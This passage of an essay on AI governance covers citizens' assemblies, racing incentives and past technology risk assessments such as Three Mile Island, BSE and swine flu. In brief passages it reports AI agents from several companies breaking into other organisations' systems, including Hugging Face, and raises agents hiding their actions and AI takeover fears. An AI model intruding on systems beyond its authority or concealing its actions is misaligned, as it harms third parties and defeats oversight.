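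In a made-up example, a shared slowdown is worth 10 to each company, and racing is worth 4 whatever the others do. A company that slows down while any other races gets nothing. With one rival, slowing down has the higher expected value if the rival is more than 40 percent likely to slow down too, because 0.4 × 10 = 4. With five rivals who decide independently, each must be more than about 83 percent likely to slow down, because 0.83^5 is about 0.4. A company can therefore want the slowdown and still race because it is only fairly confident that each rival will slow down.

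Landemore and Tang conclude that the hunters need assurance rather than force. Assurance requires someone to verify what the companies are doing and a witness whom every side believes. The evaluators could do part of the verification, but the companies engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust the result. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of companies and governments.

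Their argument depends on the lead not being very valuable. Suppose a government values a lead at 14 if all goes well and at nothing if there is a disaster. Racing alone is then worth more to it than the shared slowdown, unless it thinks the chance of disaster is above about 29 percent. Most expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are lower than that. A government that put the chance below 29 percent would race even if it were certain that its rivals would slow down, so a witness's reassurance about those rivals would not stop it. Some American legislators do talk about superintelligence as if it were that valuable. An assembly might persuade them that the lead is worth less or that the danger is greater, but it would then be acting as an advocate and could lose the trust of the other side.

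It is also unclear what the members would witness. People chosen by lot could not inspect a data centre or tell from a company's records whether it had slowed down, so they too would depend on evaluators. They could still be useful by choosing the evaluators and setting the thresholds, which would remove the companies' influence over both.

A worldwide assembly would take years to organise, and Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in August 2026, suggests starting with something faster. The plan has three tiers:

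1. Within months, companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do for them, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft constitution for AI.
2. People from around the world would discuss and correct the draft together online, with AI systems as moderators.
3. Countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, ideally with referendums, and a global assembly would then approve, change or replace the text.

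Each tier could be used on its own if there were no time for the next. Landemore admits that chatbot users don't represent humanity, and that models tend to flatten the world's moral differences. The public would also find it hard to see how a model had turned millions of answers into a single text. Landemore suggests using several companies' models, so that there is a record of where their outputs differ, but concedes that a few companies would still control them all. The finished constitution would not be legally binding. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it would make violations embarrassing and, over decades, give governments something to cite.

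That is slow protection against a disaster many experts think could come within a few years. The plan's questions also don't mention any particular danger. If asked what AI should never do, people may answer "take my job" or "spy on me", as the Swiss and Belgian results suggest, and never mention an engineered pandemic. This is partly deliberate, because Landemore thinks fear of doom is a terrible way to organise people and wants them to write a hopeful account of what AI is for. A consultation with that purpose could succeed and still tell legislators little about catastrophic risk.

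Other campaigners want assemblies to be a permanent part of government. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hoped that a global assembly then forming to discuss climate change could move on to AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing assembly on AI for the UK. In July 2026, the Citizens' Track on AI, which campaigns to build public deliberation into international talks, sent suggestions for the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

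A standing assembly could respond faster, because its members would already be in place and could meet within weeks of an incident. Belgium's panel was fast for this kind of work, but it presented its results four and a half months after the invitations went out, and the organisers had needed time to prepare before that. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) includes a cheaper option, which is to pay existing assemblies to take on AI. A standing climate assembly, for example, would consider AI's environmental impact. The drawback is that these assemblies would discuss the AI harms closest to their own subject, and there is no standing assembly on pandemics or weapons.

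### What an assembly should decide

Xiyue (2026), a supporter of assemblies, argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that speed matters less if assemblies stay away from emergencies. The essay divides the work into four tasks. Assemblies should say what a society values and how much risk it will accept in pursuing it, and judge afterwards whether institutions behaved legitimately. They should not diagnose technical incidents, because that takes speed and specialist knowledge and sharing the details with a large group could itself be dangerous. In an emergency, officials should choose the response, within limits that an assembly has helped to set beforehand.

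The events of 2026 fit this division quite well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, 40 residents could not have worked out what the agents had done. But residents could have decided in advance how soon a company must tell the public about a break-in, and when a government may cut off access to a model, as the US government did for foreign users of two Anthropic models in June.

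Citizens' assemblies would find it hard to review institutions because they usually have no power to make anyone attend or hand over documents. New York's city council, by contrast, subpoenaed two witnesses for its October hearing. Unless a legislature gave it those powers, an assembly could judge OpenAI's conduct only on what OpenAI chose to reveal.

The evidence that assemblies can set an acceptable level of risk is weaker than Xiyue suggests. The essay cites France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, whose 150 members proposed ways to cut emissions fairly. But the government had already set their target, a cut of at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. The Swiss and Belgian members never set a limit for AI, and most of the South Australian jurors rejected the waste without saying what risk of leaks they would accept.

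Organisers could make the task easier by putting the number in a form people can picture. Suppose experts propose that the yearly chance of an AI disaster killing a million people must stay below one in 10,000. Over 50 years, that adds up to about one in 200. Without any knowledge of computing, members could discuss whether they would accept those odds for their children, what benefits would justify them, and whether people in countries that gain little from AI should bear the same risk.

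Specialists would then have to judge whether a particular model stays within the limit. They can't do that at present, so the limit would not stop any releases.

An assembly could still decide what should happen when nobody knows whether a model is safe, because that question doesn't depend on the estimate. Members could let the company release the model until someone shows that it is dangerous, or make the company wait until it has shown that the model is safe. They could choose different rules for a chatbot that writes essays and a model that can design viruses. They would be deciding who should bear the consequences of a mistake, the kind of question the South Australian jurors answered when they refused to rely on the government's assurances.

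## Past technology assessments checked against events

South Australia never built its nuclear waste store, so nobody will find out whether the jurors who doubted its safety were right. Events have settled some older disputes about technology, which makes it possible to check whether the people advising governments warned of dangers that proved real and whether they raised false alarms.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

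Every warning, or failure to warn, ends up in one of four boxes:

| | The harm happened | The harm did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| The group raised the alarm | Hit | False alarm |
| The group did not raise the alarm | Miss | Correct dismissal |

Counting only hits would favor a group that warned about everything. Suppose two panels each consider 100 possible dangers, of which five later prove real. The first panel warns about 60, including all five, so it has no misses and 55 false alarms. The second warns about eight, including four of the five, so it has one miss and four false alarms. The first panel did better only if one miss does more harm than 51 false alarms, which would be unlikely for a food additive but quite possible for an engineered pandemic.

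Past warnings and dismissals are hard to classify as right or wrong. Few people write about a danger that a committee rightly dismissed, so there is almost no record of correct dismissals. A warning about an unlikely danger is also hard to prove wrong. If 100 advisers each warn of a different danger with a 1 percent chance of happening, and 99 of the dangers never happen, the advisers' estimates were about right.

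Evaluators of public participation have mostly used tests other than comparison with later events. The best known are nine criteria that the psychologists Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer proposed in 2000. Five concern whether the public will accept the exercise as fair, and four concern how well the organisers run it.

| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Representativeness | Participants are a broad sample of the affected public |
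| Independence | The organisers are unbiased |
| Early involvement | The public takes part as soon as value judgments matter |
| Influence | The result has a real effect on policy |
| Transparency | Outsiders can see how the group reaches its decisions |
| Access to resources | Participants have the information, experts and time they need |
| Task definition | Everyone knows what the exercise is for |
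| Structured decision-making | The group has a clear procedure for reaching its conclusions |
| Cost-effectiveness | The exercise is worth the money |

None of these criteria measures whether the participants were right. A citizens' assembly could meet all nine and still dismiss a danger that killed thousands of people a decade later. Rowe and Frewer judged the process instead of the result because evaluators seldom know the right answer when an exercise ends, and a dispute about values may not have one. That is sensible when the question is who should bear a risk, but it works less well when the question is whether a reactor will melt.

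### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, recruited Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer, the official who recruited him, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

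No commercial American reactor of the kind Rasmussen studied had melted, so his team built up the probability from smaller failures. They started with an event such as a burst pipe and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. For each system, they worked backwards to the pumps, valves and operator errors that could disable it, and used failure records for the parts. The method is weakest on failures with a shared cause. If two pumps each fail one time in 100, independently, both fail one time in 10,000. But if a maintenance mistake also disables both pumps one time in 1,000, both fail about one time in 900.

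In October 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over reactor regulation that January, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study*. The study put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, an estimate that could be up to five times too high or too low. According to its executive summary, an accident killing 1,000 or more people at any of 100 reactors was about as likely as a meteor strike killing that many in an American population centre.

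Critics attacked the summary of the study, WASH-1400. According to Bartel (2016), Representative Morris Udall took up their complaint at hearings in March 1977, telling the commission that many people thought the study misleading about how certain its conclusions were. He asked for a new summary, but the commission instead offered a technical review led by the physicist Harold Lewis.

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the possible error, partly because of how it treated failures with a shared cause. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, wrote in a footnote that he doubted the method could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience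 had proved. The reviewers also noted that the commission had not adjusted its research or rules after Rasmussen's team identified small leaks of cooling water and human error as important sources of risk.

In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of its 1975 Reactor Safety Study. On 28 March a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. Because of a misleading indicator light, the operators thought the valve had closed, and they cut back the emergency water supply. Inspectors later found that about half the core had melted, although very little radiation reached the public.

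The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak made worse by human error, so the 1975 Reactor Safety Study was right about the kind of accident to expect. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks and had made no systematic use of the study. Regulators had also ignored more specific warnings. In September 1977 the type of valve that later failed at Three Mile Island stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also interfered with the emergency water. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote that the same event at full power could well have damaged the fuel. Nobody passed this warning on to the companies running similar reactors.

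The study's probability estimate is harder to score. American reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, so at one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt by then was 2 percent. Yet the President's Commission concluded from the study's figures that such an accident "should have been expected". The two statements are compatible because the study gave a very wide range for this type of accident. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, cite it as one in 250 to one in 25,000 reactor-years, which means between 0.016 and 1.6 accidents over 400 reactor-years. They add that the estimates ignored human error, but Rasmussen's team did include operator mistakes. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* found the accident consistent with the study, but with a range that wide,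 almost any other history would have been consistent too.

American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt. At the study's rate, between 0.2 and 0.25 core melts would be expected over the whole period, so one is unlucky but not extraordinary. Robert Budnitz, who served on Lewis's review, told an audience 40 years later that the frequencies had been "more or less right". Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on critiques from the electricity industry's research institute, had concluded that the risk was probably about 12 times lower than Rasmussen's team estimated. One accident can't settle which estimate was closer, and regulators' changes after Three Mile Island altered the risk being measured.

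The study did badly by Rowe and Frewer's criteria. It had no public participants, its first sponsor promoted the industry, and Lewis and colleagues called the document "inscrutable". It still contained the most important warning. The hearings and the review corrected its overconfident summary, but they could not make regulators act on its sound parts.

### The Southwood working party and BSE

In 1988 British ministers asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood, whether bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease) threatened people. None of them specialised in brain diseases of this kind. They reasoned partly from scrapie, a similar disease that sheep had carried for more than two centuries without any sign of harm to people who ate them.

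The Southwood working party reported in February 1989 that it was "most unlikely that BSE will have any implications for human health", but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. It recommended some precautions, including keeping certain cattle organs out of baby food. Southwood later told a journalist that the group had considered banning cattle brains from all food but thought a ban was politically hopeless. The government introduced a broader ban on such organs later that year.

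For the next seven years, ministers and officials quoted the reassurance and mostly left out the warning attached to it. In March 1996 the health secretary told parliament that BSE was the most likely explanation for a new form of the fatal brain disease CJD in ten young people. The disease has killed 178 people in Britain. In 2000, Oxford epidemiologists modelling the deaths so far estimated that the eventual total would be between 63 and 136,000.

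A public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips reported in October 2000. It found that the government had not lied, because officials believed the risk to people was remote, but that they had treated a provisional opinion as established. Phillips traced this to a "consuming fear of provoking an irrational public scare". Officials made a missed danger worse by trying to avoid a false alarm. According to the Health Foundation, a British health charity, the inquiry recommended taking reasonable precautions in future even when a risk to people seems unlikely.

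The working party's forecast is harder to judge than its reputation suggests. The four scientists identified the risk, and the later disaster does not prove that "most unlikely" was wrong. If they meant a 5 percent chance, they may have been right. But a 5 percent chance of a fatal disease among some 50 million people who ate British beef would have justified much stronger measures than ministers took. Because the group gave no figure, ministers could treat "most unlikely" as meaning there was no risk.

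### Brooksley Born and derivatives

Over-the-counter derivatives are private contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company repays its debts. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small US market regulator, asked for public comments on whether the rules for these contracts needed to change. *Lessons Learned?*, a teaching case on the episode, puts the contracts' notional value at $29 trillion. Notional value is the sum used to calculate payments, and far less money was at risk.

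Born had only asked questions, but Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission objected publicly within hours. Lawrence Summers, a senior Treasury official, had reportedly called her beforehand to say that 13 bankers in his office thought the move would "cause the worst financial crisis since World War II" (Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*).

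The dispute reached Congress that summer. Born told the House banking committee that a bill before it would prevent her agency from acting in an emergency in this market (Born 1998, *Testimony of Brooksley Born*). Hawke, a Treasury under secretary, argued for a law that the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission had jointly proposed. An official from the OCC, which supervises national banks, saw no need for significant changes and warned that Born's plans could drive the business abroad.

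In September 1998, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for other banks to rescue it. In testimony published by the CFTC (1998), Born told the committee on 1 October that the episode should be a "wakeup call about the unknown risks" to the American economy and financial stability worldwide.

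Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wanted the agency to consider regulating over-the-counter derivatives. Congress instead temporarily barred the CFTC from making new rules on these contracts while it waited for a report from the main financial regulators. Born, the only one of those regulators who had disagreed, left office in June 1999, and the report appeared that November. At a later hearing, the U.S. Senate agriculture committee discussed the regulators' "unanimous findings". In December 2000 Congress passed a law that kept most of these contracts outside the CFTC's control.

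The insurer AIG had sold derivatives that promised to cover losses on mortgage investments, and in 2008 it needed an $85 billion government loan to survive. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that over-the-counter derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis. Born was one of the commission's ten members, so it was not an independent judge of her warnings, and four other members dissented from its report.

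Born was right about the kind of danger, but she gave no probability, and the mortgage derivatives that ruined AIG hardly existed in 1998. Nobody knows whether the rules she might have written would have prevented the crisis. Nobody can test Summers's warning either, because regulators never took the step the bankers feared.

The case also shows how easily a hearing can be credited with foresight. Born was right and the OCC's official was too confident, and the record contains both views. Because a hearing produces no joint conclusion, it gets credit if any witness names the danger, even if every legislator in the room believes someone else. Judging a hearing by what the legislators did next is fairer, and by that standard this one failed.

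### The Office of Technology Assessment

From 1972 to 1995 Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, approved its studies. For each study, staff consulted a panel of experts and interested groups, then set out policy options without choosing between them.

Some of the Office of Technology Assessment's reports dealt with catastrophes. In 1988 its analysts studied President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles and found a significant chance that it would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. In 1993 they estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores, released upwind of Washington, could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. Events have tested neither judgment, because the United States never built the shield and nobody has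 carried out an anthrax attack on that scale. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, but they provide little evidence of what a large release would do.

Evaluations of the Office of Technology Assessment have mostly asked whether its work was balanced and useful. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber explained its neutrality as a way to survive in a legislature where either party could punish it for taking sides. The strategy worked for two decades. But because the office never made recommendations, few members had a reason to defend its budget of about $22 million a year when Republicans, who had won both chambers in 1994, looked for savings in Congress's own spending. Critics also complained that its studies, which often took well over a year, came too late to be useful.

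Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment for reasons other than wrong forecasts, and the best-known accounts of its work don't count how many of them were right or wrong. Its reports are still online, so somebody could draw 50 at random and score every forecast in them. Random selection would matter because an admirer or a critic could easily find 50 reports that suited their case.

### Late lessons and false alarms

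The best-known collection of ignored warnings is the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001. It covers 14 hazards, including radiation, asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Its editors asked each chapter's writer when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities did about it. For asbestos, that warning came in 1898, about a century before Britain banned it completely. The editors argue that such delays happen because the costs of prevention are immediate and easy to count, while the costs of doing nothing come later and fall on people who are harder to identify.

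All 14 chapters cover hazards that turned out to be real, so the volume can show that warnings came before disasters but not how often warnings are right. If scientists issued 28 equally credible warnings over the same period, half were right, but if they issued 1,400, only 1 percent were, and a government that acted on all of them would have wasted a great deal of money. To fill this gap, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. The European Environment Agency commissioned a chapter on false alarms for the second volume, published in 2013.

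That chapter is by Hansen and Tickner, who collected 88 supposed false alarms, mostly from books by critics of regulation. They counted an alarm as false only if a government had acted on it and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the danger did not exist. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks. For another third the evidence was still uncertain. In most of the others, regulators had never acted, or the critics had looked at only one of several dangers, or the precaution had created a different risk. Only four passed the test:

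- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.
- In 1976 the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin.
- American regulators were slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs in food.

The critics had presumably chosen their strongest examples, so four false alarms out of 88 is strikingly few. But the count does not measure how often warnings in general are false. Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that an earlier version of the study had called some highly uncertain risks "real", for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. The share of false alarms is also higher if the undecided third is left out, at about one settled case in eight (four false alarms against roughly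 30 real risks).

The definition matters even more for judging a discussion format. Hansen and Tickner exclude the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government stopped vaccinating. But the claim was false, and it led some British parents to refuse the vaccine. If a legislative hearing or lay panel had endorsed it, that would count against the format.

Denmark banned food irradiation in 1989 after a consensus conference. By Hansen and Tickner's test, the worry that irradiated food harms the people who eat it was a false alarm. The Danish panellists may have had other objections, such as a fear that producers would use irradiation to hide poor hygiene, so the verdict is not certain. The case does show that a conference can influence legislation without having judged the issue well.

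The 1976 swine flu warning was a false alarm, but it may have been worth raising. In January a new flu virus, similar to the one that killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, infected 12 soldiers in New Jersey, killing one. Every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic. President Ford approved a $135 million vaccination programme, and about 40 million people were vaccinated. The epidemic never came, and the vaccination caused some deaths.

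The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. Spending $135 million on a vaccine that could prevent losses of that size made financial sense if the chance of a pandemic was above roughly 2 to 3.5 percent. If the vaccine could prevent only half of the losses, the chance had to be above about 4 to 7 percent. Many reasonable people would have put the chance higher than that in early 1976.

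The experts erred in how they considered their options. One member of the vaccine advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. The minutes contain no real discussion of this. According to some accounts, the director of the Center for Disease Control and a few members rejected the idea during a break because distributing the vaccine would take too long. That could have been a good reason, but nobody outside the conversation had a chance to question it.

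### What could be scored for AI

Nobody can yet tell whether assessments of catastrophic AI risk are right. No AI system has caused a disaster on the scale of a million deaths, but that does not make the warnings false, since most of the forecasts run to 2050 or 2100. Precautions also make warnings harder to check. In 2023 Dario Amodei warned senators that AI might soon help people make biological weapons, and several developers later added safeguards. If no such attack happens, it will be hard to say whether the warning was wrong or whether people heeded it and prevented the attack.

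Warnings about AI dangers smaller than extinction can already be checked. In July 2023 Stuart Russell told senators that an AI system that broke into other computers should trigger a kill switch. Three years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Russell had raised that danger at the hearing, which is evidence that he understood how these systems might misbehave, but only weak evidence about the risk of extinction. Similarly, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions has so far provided little evidence about their accuracy on long-term ones.

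Some forecasts will come due within five years:

| Forecast | Who made it | Due | Difficulty in scoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance that companies automate AI research | Daniel Kokotajlo, at the Senate's "Rogue AI" hearing | End of 2028 | People may disagree about how much human supervision still counts as automated |
| 50% chance that the US, Britain or the EU restricts a model's first release on safety grounds | The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | 2030 | A near miss, such as suspending access later, counts as a failure |
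| 21.5% chance of catastrophe through dangerous AI capabilities | The Delphi study's experts | September 2030 | It assumes that nobody adds new AI safeguards |
| About 16% chance of an AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Implied by the institute's panel | 2031 | Investigators must agree that AI was the cause |

Most warnings at hearings and briefings would not fit in this table. Geoffrey Hinton warned in September 2026 that perhaps a year remained to set limits on AI, but he named no event to check. Jacob Coxon described an event as "more likely than not" without giving a date. Citizens' assemblies and consensus conferences have made almost no forecasts about severe AI risks, so there is little to score.

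Nuclear regulators found a partial way to assess risk despite having few accidents to study. After the Lewis review, they began to examine incidents at American reactors and estimate the chance that each could have gone on to damage the core. An incident with a chance of at least one in a million counts as a precursor, and one with a chance of at least one in 1,000 counts as significant. Ten incidents in a year at one in 1,000 each would add up to 0.01 expected accidents. Regulators can see whether this total is rising without waiting for a core to melt.

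An expert panel could do the same for AI incidents. For the Hugging Face break-in, it would estimate the chance that the agents would have caused mass harm if, say, they had reached a hospital network or nobody had stopped them. The reactor estimates rest on detailed models of how each plant can fail. Nobody has such a model for AI agents, so the first estimates would be little better than guesses. The panel would also need to hear about every serious incident, including those that companies would prefer to keep private.

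## Who sets the question and who is in the room

A group can assess only the dangers it discusses. Many discussions of AI have not covered catastrophic risk, either because the organisers' question left it out or because nobody present was likely to raise it.

### Power over the agenda

Political scientists have long treated the choice of questions as a form of power. E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1960 that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". Two years later, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that researchers who study only open disputes miss how powerful people can keep a threatening subject from coming up at all. This kind of power is hard to study because a subject that never came up leaves few records.

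John Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy in Washington, argued in 1984 that a subject reaches the agenda when people recognise a problem, somebody has a proposal ready and the political mood is favourable. These conditions often coincide after a disaster, and the opportunity soon passes. The autumn of 2026 fits this account well, because the Hugging Face break-in gave senators a problem they could point to, and Josh Hawley had been promoting legal liability for AI companies since 2023.

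Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones added in 1993 that the public image of a subject and the body that handles it tend to change together. For many years, one sympathetic joint committee of Congress oversaw American nuclear power. As critics got people to see it as a danger, and not just a source of cheap electricity, other committees and the courts took it up. AI currently has two images in Congress. The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", and a Homeland Security subcommittee held one called "Rogue AI".

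Even when every option is on the table, the order of voting can decide the result. Suppose a committee has three equal blocs and must choose between licensing AI models, letting victims sue and passing no law:

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Licensing | Lawsuits | No law |
| B | Lawsuits | No law | Licensing |
| C | No law | Licensing | Lawsuits |

Suppose a committee has three voting blocs and, by two blocs to one, prefers licensing to lawsuits, lawsuits to no law, and no law to licensing. If it votes on two of the options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. A chair who wants licensing only has to schedule the vote between lawsuits and no law first. This is a version of a paradox that Condorcet described in the 18th century. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) cites it among its reasons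 for doubting that a public has one definite will that the right method could measure.

### Questions that excluded catastrophe

In October 2025, Stanford researchers held a deliberative poll on AI regulation with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, the participants discussed the proposals in Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people but not generative AI systems such as chatbots. The topics were AI in the workplace, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of the companies that develop and use these systems.

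A participant who worried about engineered viruses had no reason to mention them, and a mention would not have affected the results. The researchers also had control groups of 273 Americans and 67 Coloradans, which helped to show whether opinions changed because of the deliberation or because of something in the news, but couldn't reveal concerns that the questionnaire left out.

The narrow scope was defensible because most states had introduced AI bills, and legislators can use answers to a question about an actual law. The results don't rank the public's fears about AI, though the event's broad title might lead readers to think they do.

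Companies have sponsored larger exercises. Meta's Community Forum brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to consider how AI chatbots should develop and interact with people, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*. The Stanford team that ran the forum, including James Fishkin, also wrote its results report, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024).

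In November 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held an Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that the 503 participants, from the United States and India, favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before completing an action.

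In these answers, the risk is mainly to the person using the agent. Approval is a good safeguard against an agent that books the wrong flight, but a much weaker one against an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer and hides what it is doing. By October 2026, agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all intruded on other organisations' systems, according to *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026). The forum met before any of these intrusions, so the organisers can't be blamed for not discussing them. But researchers had been warning for years that agents might behave this way, and Meta was one of the sponsors.

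Academics and nonprofit groups checked the forum's briefing materials for balance and accuracy. This protects participants from slanted information on the question they were given, but it doesn't help if the question is too narrow. A briefing can be fair about how agents should treat their users without mentioning anyone else.

Public bodies and charities narrow the question too, usually to something they can control. The main examples so far are quite different from one another:

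| Exercise | Who wanted the answer | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's national deliberation, 2025 | Researchers, to inform AI regulation | Should the rules in Colorado's law apply to decision-making algorithms? |
| Meta's Community Forum | Meta | How should chatbots develop and treat people? |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | Six companies | How should companies develop and deploy AI agents? |
| Snohomish County assembly, 2026 | A county government in Washington state | How should the county use AI? |
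| Creative Commons assembly | A foundation that publishes copyright licences | How should it respond to AI training on openly licensed work? |

The 40 randomly chosen residents in Snohomish County met over three weekends. They discussed bias, accuracy and the environmental footprint of data centres, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations (New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*). A county has no power over the training of advanced models, so it was sensible to leave that topic out. The Creative Commons question, listed with similar ones in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, was also about the sponsor's own decisions. Each sponsor had good reasons for its choice, but none in the table is responsible for preventing a catastrophe, so it's unsurprising that none asked about one.

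None of them asked whether AI development should slow down. Hendrix compares five national polls from 2026, and in each one a majority of American adults, between 55 and 77 percent, said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The pollsters worded the question differently, which may account for part of the range. President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, and a company that sells AI has little reason to pay for a forum on the subject. Landemore and Tang want their proposed assembly on the pace of AI to be independent of both companies and governments.

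### The public's ranking of risks in 2023

The Collective Intelligence Project, an American nonprofit, came closer to an open question in June 2023, when it asked 1,000 Americans to rank risks from AI. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider the results and respond to them. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants saw pairs of statements about what it would take to make AI safe for the public and chose the more important one in each pair. They could also add statements of their own. A statement's score depended on how often participants chose it.

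The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool, and participants wrote the other 44. The five highest-scoring statements all came from participants, so a fixed list written by the organisers would have left them out. If origin made no difference to the scores, participants would take all five top places about once in 330 tries. Their statements may have done well partly because they were vague, since few people would vote against making sure that AI "is used to help (not hurt) people".

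The participants also changed the task. The organisers wanted to find risks that companies could measure by testing their models. But participants gave their highest scores to statements about human oversight, understanding how AI works, and how companies and governments should manage it, ahead of every specific kind of harm. The organisers had to widen their recommendations to match.

Catastrophic risk ranked fairly high. The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, and "Advanced AI", which covered fears such as AI taking over or developing a survival instinct, had the sixth-highest average score. Among the specific harms, only misuse and unreliable performance ranked above it, while discrimination, jobs and the economy, and effects on people's wellbeing ranked below it. The misuse category also included biological weapons, though it grouped them with scams, censorship and misinformation.

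However, the statement that AI models "are dangerous and should be regulated like nuclear weapons" ranked third from last among the 136 statements. People may have thought the comparison exaggerated, or agreed that AI was dangerous but disliked the remedy. The method can't distinguish these explanations. It also can't show how worried people were, because a ranking has a top and a bottom even if people are terrified of everything on it or of nothing.

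Fear of a takeover had come up in the vote, but none of the six recommendations was specifically about AI escaping control, and the organisers mentioned tests for power-seeking behaviour only in an appendix. One recommendation was that companies should develop tests for overreliance on AI, the subject of the top statement. In its reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and did not mention a takeover. Similarly, many people in Switzerland said in a questionnaire that they feared uncontrollable AI, but the assembly that followed made no proposal about it.

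The organisers also removed statements they could not act on, and gave as an example one saying that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI" at all. They had announced their criteria beforehand, and a company can't turn that statement into a test of its model. But it is a position on the most basic question about the technology, and nobody got to vote on it.

### Whether participants can change the question

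Greenpeace had made a similar complaint about the 1999 British conference on radioactive waste, where the organisers at first left out the question of whether to keep producing waste. The organisers responded by telling the panel that it could ask whatever it liked and didn't have to reach a consensus.

Wallace, the Greenpeace scientist, spoke to the panellists afterwards and found that this formal freedom had made little difference. They felt strongly responsible for agreeing on a solution, because they thought that was why they were there. Several disliked hearing from environmental groups that the problem they had come to solve had no solution. Wallace also points out that widening a remit takes time, which a panel with a report to write doesn't have. One of the speakers invited to the preparatory weekend dropped out at short notice, so nobody at that stage questioned whether Britain should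 go on reprocessing nuclear fuel, and the organisers made no effort to correct this.

Wallace wanted to end nuclear power and would have preferred a different question, so this account is not neutral. It also doesn't fully show that the panel was trapped, since the panel did say that Britain should not expand nuclear power until it could deal with the waste. The account is more convincing about how the panellists felt about their task. People who give up several weekends to work on a problem want to help, and rejecting the question can feel like failing to do the job.

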